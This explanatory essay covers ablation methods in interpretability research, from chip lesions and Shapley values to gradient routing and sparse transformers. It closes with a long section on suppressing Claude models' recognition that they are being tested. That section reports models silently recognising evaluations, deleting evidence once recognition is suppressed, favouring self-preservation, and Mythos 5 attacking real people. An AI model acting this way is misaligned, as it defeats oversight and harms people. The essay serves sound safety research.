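Some of the 385 transistors stopped only one game when removed. Calling one of these the Donkey Kong transistor would be, in Jonas and Kording's words, "grossly misleading", because a transistor belongs to some simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use. Suppose that Donkey Kong, as it starts, adds two numbers that require a carry in the fifth digit, and that the other two games don't need that carry. Removing a transistor that handles the carry would stop only Donkey Kong among the three games, but it would also stop any other program that needed the same carry. Testing three games therefore shows which of them need the transistor, but doesn't establish what the transistor does.

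The lesions are hard to interpret because starting a game involves many different operations. Better statistics would not help, because the simulation gives the same result every time, so chance cannot explain why a lesion stops only one game. General damage cannot explain it either, because the other games still start. A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders would form a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. For the same reason, a narrow task such as choosing between "is" and "are" is a better test of an attention head than a broad exam.

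In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected that brains have far more redundancy than chips, with circuits that can take over when others fail. That is true, but if single cuts give misleading results in a chip, which has little redundancy, they should be even harder to interpret in a system with many backups. Language models also have backups.

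### A network that plays Space Invaders

Some neuroscientists who had read the chip study wanted to know whether cutting several parts at once would work better. They lesioned a 19-neuron, 51-connection neural network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen both its layout and its weights. The network averaged 337 points, more than random play (148) but far less than a person (1,652).

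They began by cutting every neuron and every connection, one at a time. The most damaging cut was to a connection from one neuron back to itself. But when they cut that whole neuron, including this connection and its ten others, the score hardly changed.

The neuron represents the choice to do nothing. One of the network's inputs excites it and the loop suppresses it, so it stays silent in the intact network. Without the loop, the neuron becomes so active that after about 150 steps the network starts choosing to do nothing and scores far fewer points. Cutting the exciting input as well prevents this. When a second lesion repairs the damage from the first, neuroscientists call it a Sprague effect, after a discovery in cats. The monkeys that went back to using a numb arm once both arms were numb showed the same pattern.

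If normal play counts as 1 and the frozen network as 0, the scores are roughly:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing cut | 1 |
| Loop cut | 0 |
| Input cut | 1 |
| Both cut | 1 |

Judging by the single cuts, the loop is vital and the input does nothing. To give each part credit over many combinations, the researchers used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. The calculation starts with every part cut and restores the parts one by one, noting how much the score changes as each one returns. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With two parts there are only two orders:

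| Order of restoring | Change when the loop returns | Change when the input returns |
|---|---|---|
| Loop first, then input | 0 | 0 |
| Input first, then loop | +1 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The two values always add up to the difference between the score with everything intact and the score with everything cut. Here that difference is 0. The input now gets a negative value because it lowers the score whenever the loop is missing.

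In the real network, the loop had the highest value of any connection, and the input's connection to the do-nothing neuron had a large negative one. The do-nothing neuron had seemed unimportant when the researchers cut it alone, but it now ranked as the most influential neuron. They could not test every combination, since 51 connections can be cut in about 2 quadrillion ways, so they sampled 1,000 cutting orders. This gave about 70,000 different combinations of lesions across the neurons and connections.

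The researchers concluded that cutting one part at a time gives results that are coherent but biased. The coherence makes the bias easier to overlook. They also measured how much each single cut changed the correlations among the neurons' activities, and these changes broadly agreed with the damage to the score. That agreement is less reassuring than usual because both measures came from single cuts and so missed the same things.

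Shapley values also have limits. They can't distinguish between two parts that contribute independently, two that can replace each other and two that are both needed. In each case, both parts get a value of 0.5, although their interactions are 0, −1 and +1 respectively. The researchers therefore had to calculate interactions between pairs separately. A negative value also doesn't mean that removing the part would improve the intact network. Cutting the input alone, for example, didn't change the score.

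Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for interactions in 129 transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from written programs. In 99 of them, the interactions were negligible for every component and every pair of inputs. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on these models, so a method that cuts one component at a time may perform better on them than on a model that has learned from data.

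### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even in a network small enough to search completely, ablation may not identify a single circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside that circuit and running what was left. Eighty-five different circuits gave the right answer every time.

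For each of these circuits, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 45,543 interpretations that fitted the circuits' activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. One neuron can have several interpretations because the gate it appears to compute depends on which activations count as "on". For example, if a neuron's activation is about 0 when both inputs are 0, about 1 when one of them is 1, and about 2 when both are, then it computes OR with a threshold of 0.5 and AND with a threshold of 1.5, and both interpretations fit every measurement.

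Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and searching the network for neurons that behave like the steps of each. The formulas amount to "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested each match by activation patching, requiring the output to change exactly as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

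Other networks gave similar results. Among those trained on various logic gates, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match in the search that started from formulas. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

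These totals overstate the number of truly different explanations, because adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Networks trained on up to four gates at once also had fewer explanations than networks trained on one, and a language model performs far more than four tasks. But even two different formulas passing the same strict test show that passing it does not establish how a network computes something. Méloux and colleagues point out that choosing the smallest circuit would not establish this either, since an explanation is not wrong merely because it needs one more neuron.

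A circuit that works alone is sufficient for the behaviour, but the intact network may rely on another one. Cutting each circuit out of the intact network would narrow the candidates, though it could wrongly rule out a circuit if another can take over its role. Someone who only wants to predict or control the output may not need to choose between the candidates.

### Deciding where an ability will go

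Researchers can train a network so that an ability develops in a place they have chosen, instead of searching for it. Gradient routing does this by restricting which weights each training example can adjust, whereas in ordinary training every example can adjust every weight.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method and tried it on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and directed what the model learned from them into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they ablated those neurons. They then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text to repair general damage, and finally tried to bring the lost ability back with 20 steps on two passages about hazardous biology. The table shows how much worse the model became at predicting text,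 measured as the rise in its loss:

| Text | Rise in loss after the cut | Rise in loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 chosen tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Immediately after the cut, the model's performance had dropped more on ordinary text than on biology, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that these neurons do general work. The damage was greater for biology only after the repair, and by then the model had recovered most of its biology. Retraining on two passages is also a mild attempt. Still, the remaining damage was almost six times as large for biology as for ordinary text, and it extended well beyond the 20 tokens.

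In a much smaller model of 28 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues used the method to remove the ability to handle stories that mention forests or trees. When they had labelled only some of these stories, cutting the dedicated neurons removed more of the ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. Their explanation is that once certain neurons handle forest stories, the model also uses them on unlabelled forest stories, so most of what it learns from those ends up in the same neurons. They call this absorption. The model also performed worse on other stories, in proportion to how much of the data they had routed.

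### A cut the network has practised

An ablation usually puts later layers into a state that never occurred in training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) avoided this by switching off the part of the model dedicated to one subject during some of the training on other subjects, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and dedicated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer to biology. After training, they set these to zero. For a given level of general knowledge, the model then did worse on biology than a model trained without the articles labelled as biology, probably because other articles contain some biology too. The loss of general knowledge was small, equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the training compute. On medicine, chemistry and the environment,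 the model did worse than one trained without the biology articles but better than one trained without any of these subjects.

To find out whether the biology was really gone, Shilov and colleagues trained several models on it again until they predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Model | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally, then trained to suppress biology | 50 | 13 million |
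| Never saw biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Never saw biology or related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Dedicated part cut out | 350 | 92 million |

The ability came back in every case, but relearning it after the cut took as long as learning biology for the first time. That is much stronger evidence of removal than the loss right after an ablation, which looks the same whether knowledge is missing or blocked. Part of the delay could come from the model's slightly weaker general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance. In the later stages, its relearning looked much like that of a model that had never seen the biology articles.

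One experiment measured leakage into the rest of the network using a model that had one part dedicated to Spanish and was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens that could have changed any weight. After the dedicated part was cut, the model's Spanish was only as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the 144 million. Leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

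### Several abilities in one network

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several abilities at once. They added a few small MLP modules beside the main MLP in each layer and reserved each module for one subject. A developer could then switch on the virology modules for a vaccine laboratory and leave them off for everyone else.

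They score a model by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to predict a kind of text equally well. A score of 0.6 means that the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. In a small test with four topics of children's stories, they compared one modular network with separate models, each trained without the unwanted topics:

| Stories tested | One network with modules | Separate filtered models |
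|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Topics left in | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| A removed topic (deadlines) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Much of predicting a story about a deadline depends only on how stories generally go, so a network can score 0.61 even after the topic has been cut out. The right comparison is with a model never trained on the topic, and the modular network did slightly worse than that model.

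Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters that had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and the rest of the model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one. They also switched on all four modules, a state in which they had never trained the model. The virology score was about the same as with the virology module alone, so the modules' effects on virology interacted very little. Low-rank adapters, small additions trained after the main model is finished, separated the subjects equally well one at a time but generally interfered with each other when combined.

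The removed abilities were also about as hard to restore by retraining as they were in filtered models. But Roland and colleagues retrained on only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that a determined attacker with more data could recover part of an ability even from a filtered model. Training took no more computing power than for an ordinary model, and the modules added at most 10% to the MLP parameters in use. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between removed and retained subjects grew with size, but the results for the largest models come from a single training run each.

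Some abilities may be impossible to separate in this way. If making a vaccine and making a weapon require the same knowledge, no arrangement of modules can remove one and keep the other.

Researchers could also use these networks to test ablation itself. A researcher who doesn't know where the virology module is could try to find it by ablation. If the method fails, researchers should not trust it on an ordinary model. Success would be weaker evidence that it works on ordinary models, because they may not keep virology in one place.

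### Networks with very few connections

Gradient routing works only for abilities specified before training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks easier to take apart in general. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This sparsity discourages superposition because a neuron with few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations.

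They tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they fixed everything else at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When they ablated only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary, which had not been shown for Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits.

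A circuit that performs one task may not be specific to it. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head carries that information forward. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine. The other 32 may serve other purposes, so cutting these parts could disturb those too.

Gao and colleagues also tested an explanation by using it to predict a mistake. To determine how many brackets should close a list, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so when a very long list sits inside another, the model should close them with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about a new kind of input is good evidence for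 an explanation, because rival explanations that fit the old inputs equally well would often lead to a different prediction.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and on harder tasks some of their neurons still serve several purposes. Tests on the Wikipedia models also showed that we can't tell from a severe loss right after a cut how quickly retraining would restore the ability.

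Later work has looked at even smaller parts. A single weight can be hard to explain by itself because it can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models of about 416 million parameters that choose the next step in computer-checked proofs, with 0 to 90% of their weights fixed at zero. As its title says, conclusions about a circuit depend partly on what researchers extract and how they compare it, even in networks designed to be readable.

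Removing weights from a network that was not trained to be sparse can make its circuits larger rather than smaller. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning an image classifier made its weights look more modular, but its circuits grew on average, and it lost more accuracy when the researchers ablated random parts. The apparent modularity of the weights would have been a misleading guide to where to cut.

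## A safety use: suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested

Before releasing a language model, developers put it in invented situations where it could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence, and count how often it does. The result is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation. A model may behave well only because it recognises the scenario as a test.

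If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, developers can't solve the problem by discarding every run in which it writes that it seems to be in a test. They can address recognition more directly by suppressing the internal activity linked to it and running the same scenarios again. If the model then behaves worse, recognition may have been keeping its behaviour good. Unlike the networks with planted abilities, a released model has no known correct answer against which to check this explanation.

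### How often models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Anthropic looked for unspoken recognition in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, by training a version of the model to describe activations in words. In simulated conversations, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of recognition, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. About 29% of the conversations showed some unspoken recognition. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, only seven did (0.3%). The descriptions can contain invented details, but the lower rate in real work suggests they reflect something real.

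Rates also appear to be rising among newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the share of test transcripts in which recognition of the test seemed to shape a concrete choice. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These are percentages of transcripts, while the 7.6% for Mythos Preview is a percentage of single turns, so they cannot be compared directly.

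### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

The best-documented suppression experiment is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the 2025 report on the model's testing. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare a version from early in post-training with the finished model. Several of the features whose activity had grown most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct were related to artificial content. One responds to false statements and makes the model more likely to produce words such as "fake" and "fraud". Others respond to fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety.

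They selected these four features and six related ones, such as a feature for living in a simulation or dream. They also computed four directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". Then they suppressed the 14 directions one at a time by steering, which shifts the activation by a fixed amount at every token:

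new activation = activation − strength × direction

| Scenarios | Runs in which the intact model mentioned a test | Harmful actions, intact | Harmful actions, worst result with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first set, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often. For most of the directions, suppression raised the rate of harmful actions to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero.

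In one scenario, the model has been leaking company techniques to students and can delete the evidence before an inspection. The unmodified model refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered the model by suppressing a direction that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test. But the steered model did not reason about the deletion, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

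As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features by the same amount. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but took no harmful actions. Ten controls cannot give a *p* value below 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09, by the formula that Huang used for matched controls, and the worst of 14 directions is more likely to look extreme by chance than any single control. Still, several of the chosen directions raised the rate of harmful actions and none of the random ones did, so general disturbance is a poor explanation for the features' effects. That explanation is harder to dismiss for the four directions from prompt pairs, including the one that led to the deleted files, because the researchers did not match those to the controls in size.

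Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Even Sonnet 4.5's worst result on the first set was no higher than the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11% with nothing suppressed. On the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. The comparison puts Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because Sonnet 4 kept whatever benefit it got from recognising tests. If the suppression removed most of Sonnet 4.5's recognition, the comparison is good evidence of a real improvement.

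Results from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 make that condition look less certain. Suppressing almost any of the directions stopped that version from mentioning tests at all, and its harmful actions increased more than the finished model's did, sometimes above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that later training improved the model's behaviour whether or not it recognises a test. But the finished model may also have changed less because its recognition was less completely suppressed.

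### Later evidence

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used three directions. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that change their behaviour when observed with agents that don't. Suppressing these directions made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest change was in cooperation with users who wanted help to do harm. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

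The controls were better matched this time. The researchers derived them from pairs of unrelated sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving, and scaled them in the same way. The controls' effects were smaller or not significant. The suppressed model still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, so the result may not hold for the finished model.

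Researchers can also steer the other way, to strengthen recognition. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both tests on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open model. Suppressing recognition hardly changed how often the model favoured its own survival, but strengthening recognition lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppression may have had little effect because there was little recognition to suppress, since words suggesting it appeared in only 0.8% of the model's unsteered answers. By contrast, Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the work of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports effects in both directions, with more covert harmful behaviour after removing recognition and less after adding it.

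### What the experiments leave uncut

In the four-condition design, route A is the model's recognition that it is being tested, and route B is whatever supports good behaviour itself, such as a representation of an action as wrong. Anthropic's experiments suppressed only A. A double dissociation would also require suppressing B and checking whether the model misbehaves while still identifying the scenario as a test.

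Some unsteered runs show the pattern that the opposite cut should produce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes runs in which the model complied even though its activations indicated that it took the scenario for a test of whether it would refuse. In other runs it recognised the test without mentioning it and behaved well. Recognition therefore does not guarantee good behaviour. Most of these runs came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic selected them because monitoring had flagged them as concerning, so they do not show how often either pattern occurs.

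Cutting both routes would test Anthropic's suggestion that recognition works by reminding the model of its ethical principles. If recognition helps only in this way, suppressing it should do no further harm once the representations of those principles are removed.

The experiments also lack a control task that should need neither route. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers excluded garbled answers, and for Mythos Preview they kept the steering weak enough that such answers were rare. But a model can write fluently and still reason badly. Coding or mathematics scores under the same steering would show whether ordinary ability survives, and Anthropic reports none for either experiment.

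The steering may not be a clean cut either. Suppose the activation measures 2 along the chosen direction. Removing the direction would lower that to 0, but subtracting a fixed 5 lowers it to −3. This could go past neutral and reverse the signal, so that the model treats the scenario as more real than it would with no information either way. Anthropic describes the method as steering the model toward perceiving its situation as real. Testing several steering strengths, from none up to the one that reaches neutral, would show how much of the misconduct appears before the signal reverses.

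### Recognition that remains, and good behaviour that suffers directly

Suppression could miss part of the recognition. The main sign that it worked was that the model mentioned tests less often, but Opus 4.6 shows that what a model mentions can differ greatly from what it recognises. Anthropic also suppressed the directions one at a time, so another direction could have compensated for the suppressed one. In Mythos Preview, a direction computed from prompts about tests agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions of the activations, which suggests that the two methods detect partly different things. A stronger check would suppress several directions together, then ask the model whether it is in a test and read its activations again. If recognition survived suppression in Anthropic's experiments, the results may understate the effect of recognition.

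The opposite error is also possible. If a direction carries both recognition of the test and something else that supports good behaviour, suppressing it could cause misconduct even if recognition plays no part. Anthropic considers this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to encode ethics, but cannot rule it out. The random controls do not rule it out either, since random directions are unlikely to carry the same support for good behaviour.

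Another result from Mythos Preview shows that a single feature can have more than one role. In one run, the model searched for login credentials it did not have. Weakening a feature for unsafe code stopped the search because the model used ordinary methods instead. Strengthening it also stopped the search, because the model refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic attributes this to the feature carrying both the idea of the act and a warning against it. A feature for fake or suspicious content could similarly carry some of the wariness that helps a model reject a harmful request, in a test or outside one.

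Realistic scenarios could separate the two explanations. These invented rates of harmful action show what each predicts:

| Explanation | Obvious test, intact | Obvious test, suppressed | Realistic scenario, intact | Realistic scenario, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition kept behaviour good | 0% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Suppression damages good behaviour directly | 0% | 8% | 0% | 8% |

If the model does not recognise the realistic scenario as a test, there is no recognition to suppress, so any extra misconduct must have another cause. The financial crimes set comes closest to this case. Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned a test there, and suppression caused no harmful actions, which is weak evidence against direct damage. But the result would be the same if those prompts did not tempt the model enough.

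Tim Hua has trained models to act differently in tests. Because researchers know that recognising a test changes these models' behaviour, they can use the models to check whether a suppression method works before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

### What auditors can use it for

Auditors can hardly detect silent recognition without access to a model's internals, so Anthropic recommends making this kind of investigation a standard part of pre-release testing. Its experiments found a weakness that did not show up in the ordinary scores of zero. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*) points out that the model also did better in situations that could easily occur in real use, where it had no way to know it was being tested, which is a separate reason to believe that it improved.

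Outside testers have been more cautious. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research could not rule out that recognition was partly responsible for Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives the rate of recognition but hardly any estimate of the direction or size of its effect on behaviour. How serious a rate of 43% is depends on whether the model would have made the same choices without recognising the test. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the behavioural effects so far as "only modest", but a modest effect in one model is weak evidence about its successors.

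Developers can also choose not to rely on a compromised test. Willison quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests. This avoids false reassurance but leaves the behaviour unmeasured.

A model's misconduct still matters when the model thinks it is being tested. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment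 even if the model's reasoning treats the setting as simulated.

Models can therefore behave either worse or better when they believe a situation is artificial. Suppressing that belief might make a model more careful in some scenarios and less careful in others, and these changes could cancel out in an average. Auditors should therefore report the change for each kind of scenario.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or recognition of the test explains the difference. Repeating the scenarios with recognition suppressed would provide direct evidence on this question. Outside evaluators could run the experiment only if the developer let them read and change the model's activations.
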